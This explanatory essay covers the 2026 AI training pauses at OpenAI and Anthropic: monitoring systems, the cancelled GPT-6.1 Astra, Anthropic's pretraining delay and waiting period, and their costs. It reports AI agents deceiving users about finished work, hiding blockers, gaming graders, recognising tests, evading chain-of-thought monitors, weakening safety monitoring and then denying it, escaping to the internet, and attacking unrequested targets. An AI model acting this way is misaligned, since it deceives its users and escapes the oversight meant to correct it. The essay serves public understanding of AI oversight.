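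One result of the delay was a new monitoring system. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a small piece of text) it produces. They pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to confirm a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to stop the activity if they can't. The company estimated that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run it. It also wrote that the tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

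OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also tied the measures to the wider industry. He told journalists that the company had to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after finding that it might be a Critical risk. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap" in a briefing and said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had planned to give only a group of testers the most advanced hacking abilities at first, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also listed new internal precautions, including monitoring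 of everything the model did and an alignment evaluation that could block staff from using it.

### The second pause

Despite the new precautions, there was another incident on September 20, in a restricted training environment. On Friday, September 25, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models.

Press reports mostly linked this pause to other incidents. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, which carried an Associated Press report, noted that the pause came only hours after OpenAI disclosed several incidents from the summer in which agents searching US government websites had gone beyond what anyone had asked of them. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, added that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this. The disclosures probably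 increased the pressure on OpenAI, but the incidents were weeks or months old by then, whereas the one in the training environment had happened five days earlier.

As OpenAI described them, the September pause was broader than the August one, applying to training of its most advanced models in general rather than to particular runs and one type of training. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It did not specify the safeguards or set a date, and OpenAI itself would decide when the condition was met. It also said it expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

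After the pause began, OpenAI kept selling its existing models and launched at least two smaller ones within about a month. It is unclear when training resumed, but it had probably done so by mid-November, when OpenAI released its next flagship model after making last-minute improvements. This evidence is indirect, because such improvements do not necessarily require a large training run.

### What was wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra

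On Monday, September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more likely than its predecessor to deceive users about what it had or had not done and to act beyond what they had authorised.

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a program without changing the customer database. An agent with the first fault might repair half of the program and report that it had finished. An agent with the second fault might change the database anyway, because that is the quickest way to get the program running. An agent with both faults is worse than one with either alone, because the user relies on the agent's report to find out whether it has overstepped.

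Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, made a similar point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. He said that asking a system to achieve a goal does not give it permission to do whatever might help, and that people cannot oversee it well without an accurate account of its actions. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, added that both faults matter more when an agent can access a user's files, accounts and external services. Agents increasingly work in groups, and he warned that their interactions could amplify a failure to respect boundaries.

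Jain said the newer model behaved worse because it had become more persistent in completing tasks, the Associated Press reported, and that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Customers want persistence because an agent that gives up at the first error message isn't very useful. But a missing permission also blocks a task, and a model that games its reward may learn to get around it as it would an error. It may also learn to claim success whenever the program that grades it cannot check the work. This would explain both faults, though OpenAI has not shown that this happened.

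OpenAI said in its August announcement that it was training its models to be more honest about their actions and applying its main alignment methods at more stages of training. But six weeks later, its new flagship, GPT-6.1 Astra, was less honest about its actions than the previous one. Astra may have gone through most of its training before the changes, or the changes may not have worked well enough against the push for persistence.

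OpenAI gave no test scores when it announced the decision. Barez noted the next day that the company had not publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation. Baronchelli thought the faults posed a real risk, but pointed out that the information released did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Jain's remark that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a narrow miss, but nobody outside the company could tell what the standard was or how far the model fell short.

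### Was the model scrapped or delayed?

The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release. The New York Times also reported this (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*), but the Associated Press called it a delay.

OpenAI's statement supports the Journal's account. Jain spoke of a version that had fallen short, and AP's report of her statement included no new release date. The company said it would turn to the safety of future models, which is not how companies usually describe a product they still hope to ship. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it compared the model with GPT-6 Astra as its predecessor, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). GPT-6.1 Astra never went on sale, so "delay" accurately describes only how long customers waited for a better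 flagship.

OpenAI cancelled only the Astra model in the GPT-6.1 generation. The company sells its models in several sizes, and Sol and Terra are cheaper than Astra. 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), a Chinese report on the November launch, dates the previous version of Sol to OpenAI's developer conference in September. Altman was due to open that conference the day after the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

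| Model | What OpenAI did | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Released it | September 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled the release | September 28 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Released it at the developer conference | End of September |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Published its safety report | October 26 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Released both | November 17 |

Releasing the smaller models gave OpenAI new products to sell throughout the period, which made it easier to give up GPT-6.1 Astra. There was nothing improper about these releases, since a problem in one model need not appear in another, and less capable models can generally do less damage. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on Terra, includes tests of whether the model respected warnings and avoided deceiving users.

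### Did GPT-6.2 Astra fix the faults?

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to paying customers on November 17, 50 days after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so the delay was between two and a half and seven weeks. Customers kept access to GPT-6 Astra while they waited for the improvement. The new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

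OpenAI reported mixed results on the two faults. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those in which the model works as an agent. That suggests OpenAI had undone most of the decline in staying within bounds, though there may be exceptions. The new models were less honest about their work, as they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about when they reported on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this kind of problem, called "blocker deception".

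So seven weeks after cancelling one model partly because it misreported its work, OpenAI released another that had also become worse at reporting its work, at least in this respect. Failing to mention an obstacle can mislead a user badly, but it is usually less serious, perhaps much less, than falsely claiming to have done something. OpenAI also disclosed the problem. But these findings compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, not with the cancelled model, so they don't show how much OpenAI had repaired or whether it applied the same standard in November as in September.

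Two other findings make the good scores harder to trust. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and a model that recognises a test may behave better because of it. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Mowshowitz argued that tests tend to become more misleading as models improve, so similar scores meant that OpenAI was losing ground. His argument is plausible, but it would be a reason to discount almost any good alignment score.

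The danger from a misaligned model had grown too. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the level that had contributed to the slowdown in August. It was also the first model OpenAI released that met the framework's High threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to help develop better AI. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards so far. By November, then, a Critical rating no longer prevented a model's release if OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient.

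On October 20, OpenAI disclosed two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents had then falsely denied doing so.

Early users complained about related problems. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that testers had seen GPT-6.2 models loop unproductively, give confusing answers and stop before finishing a task. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, found Astra erratic and saw no clear progress over earlier models. Eight minutes after the launch, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer called it basically unusable.

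OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed its last-minute improvements. This is quite possible in Shumer's case, since he could hardly have tested the final version properly in eight minutes. But the company also accepted that the models needed work. Altman wrote at the launch that making them "nice to work with" would be a priority for the next releases. Ten days later, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) still described the model as "pretty misaligned". Mowshowitz complained that it often went beyond the task and aimed at what an automated grader would reward instead of what the user wanted. These are impressions, not measurements, but the faults he described resemble those for which OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

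### How much credit does OpenAI deserve?

Most of the experts who commented in September thought OpenAI had made the right decision. Barez called it "great news" that companies were willing to stop a release when safety tests fell short. Baronchelli said OpenAI was right to withhold the model and found it strange that anyone would debate it, since nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison supports the decision but also reduces the credit OpenAI is due, since we expect any ordinary manufacturer to keep a faulty product off the market.

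Barez's main reservation was that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process, and he wanted independent oversight. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared does not necessarily remove the cause, and asked for evidence that any improvement holds beyond those tests. The mixed results for GPT-6.2 Astra two months later make this a reasonable worry.

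Denis Newman-Griffis, who studies AI in health at the University of Sheffield, was more sceptical. He welcomed the decision but called it "one small step on a much larger journey". He wanted governments to set enforceable limits. He thought slowing down was not the point, and that the more AI companies talked about it, the less changed. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, had drawn a different lesson from the attack on his company in July. He argued that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, and that defenders everywhere needed broad access to AI. A quiet pause or a cancelled model does little for Delangue's aim, though OpenAI's public account of the attack helps slightly.

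Others doubted that the pauses amounted to much of a slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some of their work but that "neither is stopping". Anthropic claimed at the time that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. OpenAI's releases support Axios' view, since it released one flagship model in early September, before a pause and a cancellation, and another in mid-November, after them. OpenAI was also short of computing capacity, which gave it another reason to be selective about what it trained and launched.

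Still, the pauses required real sacrifices. OpenAI gave up two weeks of training on models it wanted to sell, delayed its largest run and accepted a permanent cost for monitoring. It then cancelled a flagship release just before its developer conference and publicly named deception as one of the reasons. A company interested only in publicity could have chosen a more flattering explanation, such as the model's power.

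OpenAI told doubters that it would hold itself to a high standard while others caught up. Jain said the company had "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment". Altman, who also favoured a joint slowdown, wrote in August that the whole field would have to agree on shared safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". OpenAI also said that month that it intended to involve outside organisations as it revised its safety framework, but it did not name any or say whether they could stop a release.

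## What did Anthropic delay, and did rivals follow?

OpenAI slowed down after its own models misbehaved. On September 12, 2026, two weeks before OpenAI's second pause, Dario Amodei argued that every frontier lab should act as if the attack on Hugging Face had been its own failure. He was the first head of a leading lab to set out a plan, though others in the industry had already called for a slowdown. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026).

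### Why Amodei changed his mind

The first of Amodei's two reasons was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mostly because models were helping to build their successors. He feared this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. Later evidence supports his claim about the speed. In November the evaluation group METR, which had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR believed much of the gain came from AI's own help, Ortutay reported.

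The second reason was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei described a swarm of agents that behaved like a fanatically devoted collective. He said they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. He called the targets unrelated to the task, whereas earlier press reports said the agents were looking for material to complete their test. He accepted that the damage was small, but worried that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

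Amodei still thinks that slowing down in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause, would have made little sense because labs would not have known what to do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. He wrote that trying to fix their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models act coherently as agents, and they deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study these failures and find out what helps.

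He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if labs spent it on alignment. They would take longer to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm the work. The public would also have more time to decide how it wants people to use the technology.

This argument is convincing for alignment research, which needs capable models to study. It is less convincing for the other uses of the time, because legislators could have started drafting rules in 2023, and labs could have started protecting their weights better, without a dangerous model to examine. A lab could also use the same reasoning to put off slowing down indefinitely, since next year's models will always teach researchers more than this year's. Amodei can only answer that the dangerous level is now close, a claim that relies heavily on his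 forecast about the botnet.

The extra year or two also depends on other companies and governments. Amodei's plan had three steps. Labs would admit embedded evaluators, then labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic promised to take only the first step unilaterally. Rivals that agree to slow down together may break competition law, so Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the European Union stopped granting such individual exemptions in 2004.

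### The steps of November 30

Eleven weeks later, Anthropic went further on its own. Its most important step was moving the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The delay did not hold back any finished model, despite headlines about a paused release.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation of models than it had at the time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in full. He said that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. He did not say in the passage what result would satisfy the company, so an outsider could not tell in January whether Anthropic had met its standard or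 had decided to stop waiting.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, Anthropic risked between an eighth and a quarter of its lead over China. The real loss should be smaller because, as Rojas found in the essay's footnotes, Anthropic was continuing its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay.

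METR's estimate gives another way to judge the size of the delay. If Anthropic permanently lost all six weeks of progress in the coming year, it would do 46 weeks' work in 52. If it was otherwise advancing twice as fast as a year earlier, it would still be advancing almost 1.8 times as fast, so a single delay of this length would leave most of the recent acceleration in place.

The staff moves could matter for longer. In the preceding months Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards for the indefinite future. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to Nolan. They came mainly from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models efficiently). These people are hard to replace, and their skills now go to safety work instead of capabilities research. How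 much this slows capabilities research depends on how large the teams were and how much of their work AI can take over.

Anthropic also reported that its staff had repaired more than 18,000 security flaws inside the company and built tightly restricted computing clusters that make its models harder to steal, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). Repairing so many flaws took effort, but one serious flaw that remains could matter more than 18,000 trivial ones.

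Some readers suspected that Anthropic gave up little by delaying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computing power for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. This is possible, since Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Another commenter replied that after such a public statement, someone inside would probably expose a fake pause. Neither had any inside evidence, and the timing is also consistent with a sincere delay.

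### How much is a 14-day wait?

Anthropic's third measure was to keep each model that advances the frontier out of capabilities research for 14 days after training. Amodei called this waiting period an experiment and a small first step. He proposed that legislation start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially.

The gaps between Anthropic's recent flagships show what these periods would mean in practice. The company announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, released Fable 5 on June 9, 63 days later, and released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 153 days after that.

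| Waiting period | Share of the 63-day gap | Share of the 153-day gap | Models needed to gain one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's trial) | 22% | 9% | 26 |
| 60 days (proposed for law) | 95% | 39% | 6 |
| 90 days (proposed for law) | 143% | 59% | 4 |

These shares are rough, because the waiting period starts when training ends, and usually only release dates are public. If Anthropic trained another frontier model between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, as the numbering suggests, the second gap is two shorter ones. Counting every Claude model would shorten the gaps further. Opus 5.5 came out in September and Haiku 5.5 in October, so 14 days would be nearly half the time between some releases. But the rule covers only models that advance the frontier, which a small, cheap model like Haiku is unlikely to do.

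Mythos Preview is a useful test case because we know that Anthropic's staff began to use it widely on February 24, 105 days before the company released Fable 5. A 14-day period starting that day would have ended on March 10, four weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos, and would have left 91 days in which Anthropic could use the model in its research. A 60-day period would have left 45 days, and a 90-day period only 15. The proposed law could therefore have kept Mythos out of most of the work on its successor, while Anthropic's own rule would have kept it out only briefly at the start.

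The last column of the table overstates the effect of waiting, because it treats each day as a day without progress, while researchers carry on with the previous model. If the new model would make them *s* times as fast, 14 days of work with the old model would take 14/*s* days with the new one, so the wait loses them 14 × (1 − 1/*s*) days. That is 2.8 days if the new model would make research 25% faster, and seven days if it would double the speed. The loss is small while AI adds little to research and rises towards the full 14 days as AI takes over. That makes sense for a rule against runaway self-improvement, but it also means that the rule may barely slow Anthropic today.

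A waiting period can also give staff time to find faults in a model before it influences the next one. Two weeks is a real improvement on the 24 hours Anthropic took for its first alignment review before wide internal use, the one for Mythos. But two weeks may still be too short to find faults that appear only after weeks of ordinary work.

The wording also leaves some room for interpretation. The period starts after training, yet Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Mythos before the company had a final one. The ban covers research *aimed at* improving capabilities, but a model that speeds up the company's software might help the safety and capabilities teams equally, and Anthropic would have to decide which purpose counts.

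### Critics who wanted more

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström found the waiting period so inadequate that he was almost speechless. In September he had compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei suggesting a speed of about 50. Häggström, who thinks the driver must stop, changed Amodei's figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

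Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control, and that nothing advances during the waits. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that point by 84 days. He considers both assumptions favourable to Anthropic. His sum leaves out the 42-day pretraining delay, but including it gives only 126 days, or about four months.

Amodei's proposal for legislation looks much better by the same calculation. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 360 to 540 days, roughly the lower half of the year or two that Amodei wants. Häggström acknowledges the longer waits but objects that Amodei will not adopt them without guarantees that competitors will do the same. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or prevent it, unconditionally.

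Amodei would reject the premise that Anthropic is on such a course. In the November essay, he gave three reasons for not stopping: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He described halting AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

Häggström wants Anthropic to stop even if nobody else does. "Infeasible" is a good objection to a worldwide stop, which would require rival companies and governments to agree, but one company can stop alone, and OpenAI had just stopped some of its training twice. So Amodei has to argue that stopping alone is "undesirable", which depends on his belief that a careful company at the frontier makes everyone safer by raising the industry's standards.

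Mowshowitz took a position between the two. He agreed that today's safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems, that carelessness could make the risks much worse, and that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions. But he complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that good choices can make the risks of far more powerful AI very small. He also considers even Anthropic's best standards "woefully inadequate". If he is right, getting other labs to copy them does not achieve enough to justify the race that Anthropic's progress encourages.

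The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit working to reduce large-scale risks from AI, had already organised a coalition against Anthropic. A few days before Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, the coalition said in a statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, Nolan reported. On the day trading began, more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. One speaker, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic over safety.

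The coalition's statement came before the delay became public, so it doesn't assess the delay, but it does show the opposition Anthropic faced. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, and some of them argued that it had pushed the whole industry closer to recursive self-improvement. The waiting period addresses that complaint directly, but abstaining for two weeks is much weaker than a ban.

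### What the other labs did

Rivals quickly supported the September essay, but in the five days after November 30, none is known to have postponed a training run or adopted a waiting period in response. Five days is a short time for such a large decision, and companies do not always announce these decisions.

OpenAI came closest to following. Within about a day of the September essay, Sam Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei about the need to pace frontier AI development, and he promised to match the commitment on embedded evaluators. He said pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks. He also accepted that putting safety first would require sacrifices, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

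OpenAI paused training less than two weeks later. The pause followed an incident in which an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, as Lotz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Amodei's essay shouldn't be credited for the pause, but it may have made it easier to pause in public, since OpenAI's main rival had just called for slower progress.

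That autumn Altman explained to his employees three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to pace AI at all, let alone to get every frontier developer to agree on a method.

On November 30, hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that labs would agree on the limits together and put safeguards in place before each step up. The proposal differs from Amodei's waiting period, which restricts how soon a lab can use one model to improve the next. Nobody has yet agreed on how to measure capability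 relative to people, and Altman and Brockman also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Lotz reported no new delay at OpenAI like Anthropic's.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said of the September essay that the "direction is correct" but the details needed refining, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Google does not appear to have replied publicly to the November steps. Rojas noted in early December that Google and OpenAI had both kept updating their models frequently.

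Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right" in reply to the first essay. He did not commit his company to anything in the post, and it is unclear whether SpaceXAI changed any of its plans.

Meta openly disagreed with calls for a coordinated slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg said on September 16 that each AI company must make sure its own technology is safe, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He argued that companies already have strong commercial and legal reasons to build safe systems. He also said that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, as Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026) reported. If safety was the main reason, Meta's voluntary delay was longer than the one Anthropic now planned.

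Meta released new Muse models a month after Amodei's first essay. Its refusal to take part in pacing made a voluntary agreement among all the American labs much less likely. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, concluded that the launch ended any hope for pacing, since a joint effort fails if one party refuses. That conclusion was premature, at least for unilateral steps, because Anthropic announced its own delay seven weeks later.

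The Chinese government rejected the September call. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, spoke of "fearmongering" and malicious competition, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Amodei had written in the same essay that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, which made it harder for Beijing to agree. President Trump also opposed slowing down, arguing that the United States was leading China and should stay ahead. Guo spoke only for the Chinese government, and it is unclear whether China's leading labs, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, responded to either essay or delayed anything because of it.

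## What does waiting cost a lab?

Anthropic announced its delay while Google, Meta and OpenAI went on improving and selling their models. A lab that waits while its competitors continue may lose customers and some staff, disappoint investors and pay for computers it cannot use as planned. Even a few weeks' delay could cost a fast-growing lab billions of dollars in revenue, though Anthropic can now afford a loss of that size.

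### Customers and ageing models

Customers can move between labs quickly. Fortune (2026) described Anthropic as a former underdog that had won over many professionals, who used its software for coding and other work. In May its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) passed $47 billion. OpenAI's was over $40 billion, though the two companies may calculate it differently. According to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), Anthropic had 11,900 business customers that each brought in more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. Most had become large customers within about a year, and some could presumably leave just as quickly if a rival had a clearly better model.

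A business that has built software around one model has to test any replacement and often rewrite the instructions it gives the model. This extra work protects a lab from losing such customers during a delay of a few weeks, but probably not during one of many months.

New models also bring a rush of demand. A week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's head of product, Thibault Sottiaux, called the demand "unprecedented" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*). A lab that holds back such a model gets that demand later or loses part of it to a competitor.

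A finished model loses value while a lab holds it back, because rivals keep improving theirs. Suppose a model would lead the market for 17 weeks before a rival overtook it. If the lab delays release by six weeks and the rival keeps to its schedule, the model leads for only 11 weeks, a loss of more than a third. Google lost its whole lead in chatbots this way by holding back LaMDA.

A lab that delays pretraining can keep improving its methods, but so can its rivals. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the day before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Google DeepMind credited AI's self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

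### Computers that a lab pays for either way

Labs reserve computing capacity years ahead. In October, Anthropic disclosed contracts worth $630 billion with suppliers such as Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. Tully found that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of this, or $441 billion, and must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amended filing a week later put the company's total computing commitments at $895.4 billion. The two totals may not cover the same kinds of contract.

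In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing. At that rate, six weeks of computing costs about $2.6 billion. Anthropic would waste all of that during a delay only if every machine stood idle, but it can use many of the chips meant for pretraining to serve customers, test models or run smaller experiments. The loss is the difference in value between the planned use and the next best one, which may be small for a lab short of capacity for its customers.

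Long contracts put more lasting pressure on a lab. It signs them because it expects much higher revenue in a few years, and it needs better models to earn it. A single six-week delay makes little difference, but repeated delays could leave the lab with bills it had expected to pay with revenue from future models.

### Investors

Anthropic's public shareholders cannot force it to move faster. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its mission of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board. The seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally.

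Shareholders can still sell, and Anthropic may need more of their money. It had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before it raised $81 billion on the stock market. Together, these sums cover less than a quarter of its computing commitments, so the rest has to come from future revenue or new funding. When it raised $65 billion from private investors in May, it said the money would help expand its computing capacity and pay for safety research (Anthropic, 2026).

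Some investors were wary of Anthropic's caution before it went public. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's status as a public benefit corporation could lead some investors to put a lower value on its shares. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what the company earns from its best models.

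The delay also came at a delicate time for Anthropic. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had returned to an operating loss and that revenue had risen 47% from the previous quarter, after rising 144% the quarter before. A 47% quarterly rise is still fast, but investors who valued Anthropic at well over a trillion dollars were paying for years of rapid growth.

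### Staff

Waiting may drive away some employees and keep others. Researchers who joined a lab to build the most powerful models may not want to spend months on security, and those who hold shares also lose money if a delay hurts the company. Anthropic is asking more than 100 technical employees to change the kind of work they do, and a rival could offer them their old kind of work.

But labs have also lost people because they moved too fast. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, linked OpenAI's interest in slowing down to a wave of resignations and public warnings from researchers. In September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the major labs of racing recklessly towards superintelligence.

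Amodei says caution also helps Anthropic recruit. He wrote that many of Anthropic's recruits came because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice, he says, and customers sometimes have a similar effect. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly because they want Anthropic to hire them, which would lead other labs to overestimate how much it matters to recruits.

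It is hard to tell which group of employees is larger. The July letter on pacing drew 1,386 signatures, which suggests that many employees would accept a slower pace. But the signers asked for help with a coordinated slowdown, which would not put their own employer at a disadvantage.

### What six weeks might cost

A simple model gives a rough estimate of the lost revenue. Let *R(t)* be the lab's annualised revenue at time *t*, and suppose that a delay of length *d* shifts the whole revenue path later. At each moment, the lab then earns *R(t − d)* instead of *R(t)*. Over a period from 0 to *T*, the total loss is approximately:

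*d* × (*R(T)* − *R(0)*)

A delay of length *d* keeps the lab at its low starting revenue for *d* longer and gives it *d* less time at its high final revenue. The loss therefore depends on how much revenue grows, not on how large it is. If annualised revenue rises from $50 billion to $100 billion, a six-week delay costs 6/52 of the $50 billion rise, or about $5.8 billion.

Sacra, a research firm that tracks private companies, estimates that Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, $65 billion in July 2026 and $80 billion at the end of October. The last row of the table assumes that the run rate keeps rising by $15 billion every three months, as it did between July and October.

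| Period | Annualised revenue | Loss from a six-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | $50 billion to $100 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 to end of October 2026 | $9 billion to $80 billion | $8.2 billion |
| Anthropic, July to October 2026 | $65 billion to $80 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Anthropic, the following 12 months | $80 billion to $140 billion | $6.9 billion |

Anthropic's reported revenue gives a similar result without relying on estimated run rates. The company took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If its revenue had followed the same path six weeks later, it would have lost about six weeks of third-quarter revenue, or $7.8 billion, and gained about six weeks at the level of late 2025, or $0.9 billion. The net loss would have been $6.9 billion, about a fifth of what it took in. The same delay would barely reduce the revenue of a mature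 company growing 5% a year.

These figures are upper bounds on what Anthropic loses from the delay, because they are calculated as if the delay postponed all growth. But the current Claude models stay on sale, as Rojas noted, so new customers can still sign up and existing ones can use them more. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 only three weeks before the announcement, so its customers already had a recent model. Anthropic also expects to make up some of the lost time.

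A delay also reduces a lab's profit by less than its revenue, because a lab with fewer sales needs less computing power to serve them. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent about 48 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue. But contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel limit how much it would save.

The upper bound does not cover customers who leave during the delay and don't return. If customers worth 5% of its October run rate stayed away for a year, Anthropic would lose another $4 billion. This would be more likely if the delay were long or a rival released a much better model in the meantime.

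Even $8.2 billion is only about a tenth of what Anthropic raised on the stock market. A smaller lab with less cash might not survive an equally long delay, especially if it had only one product and had to raise money soon.

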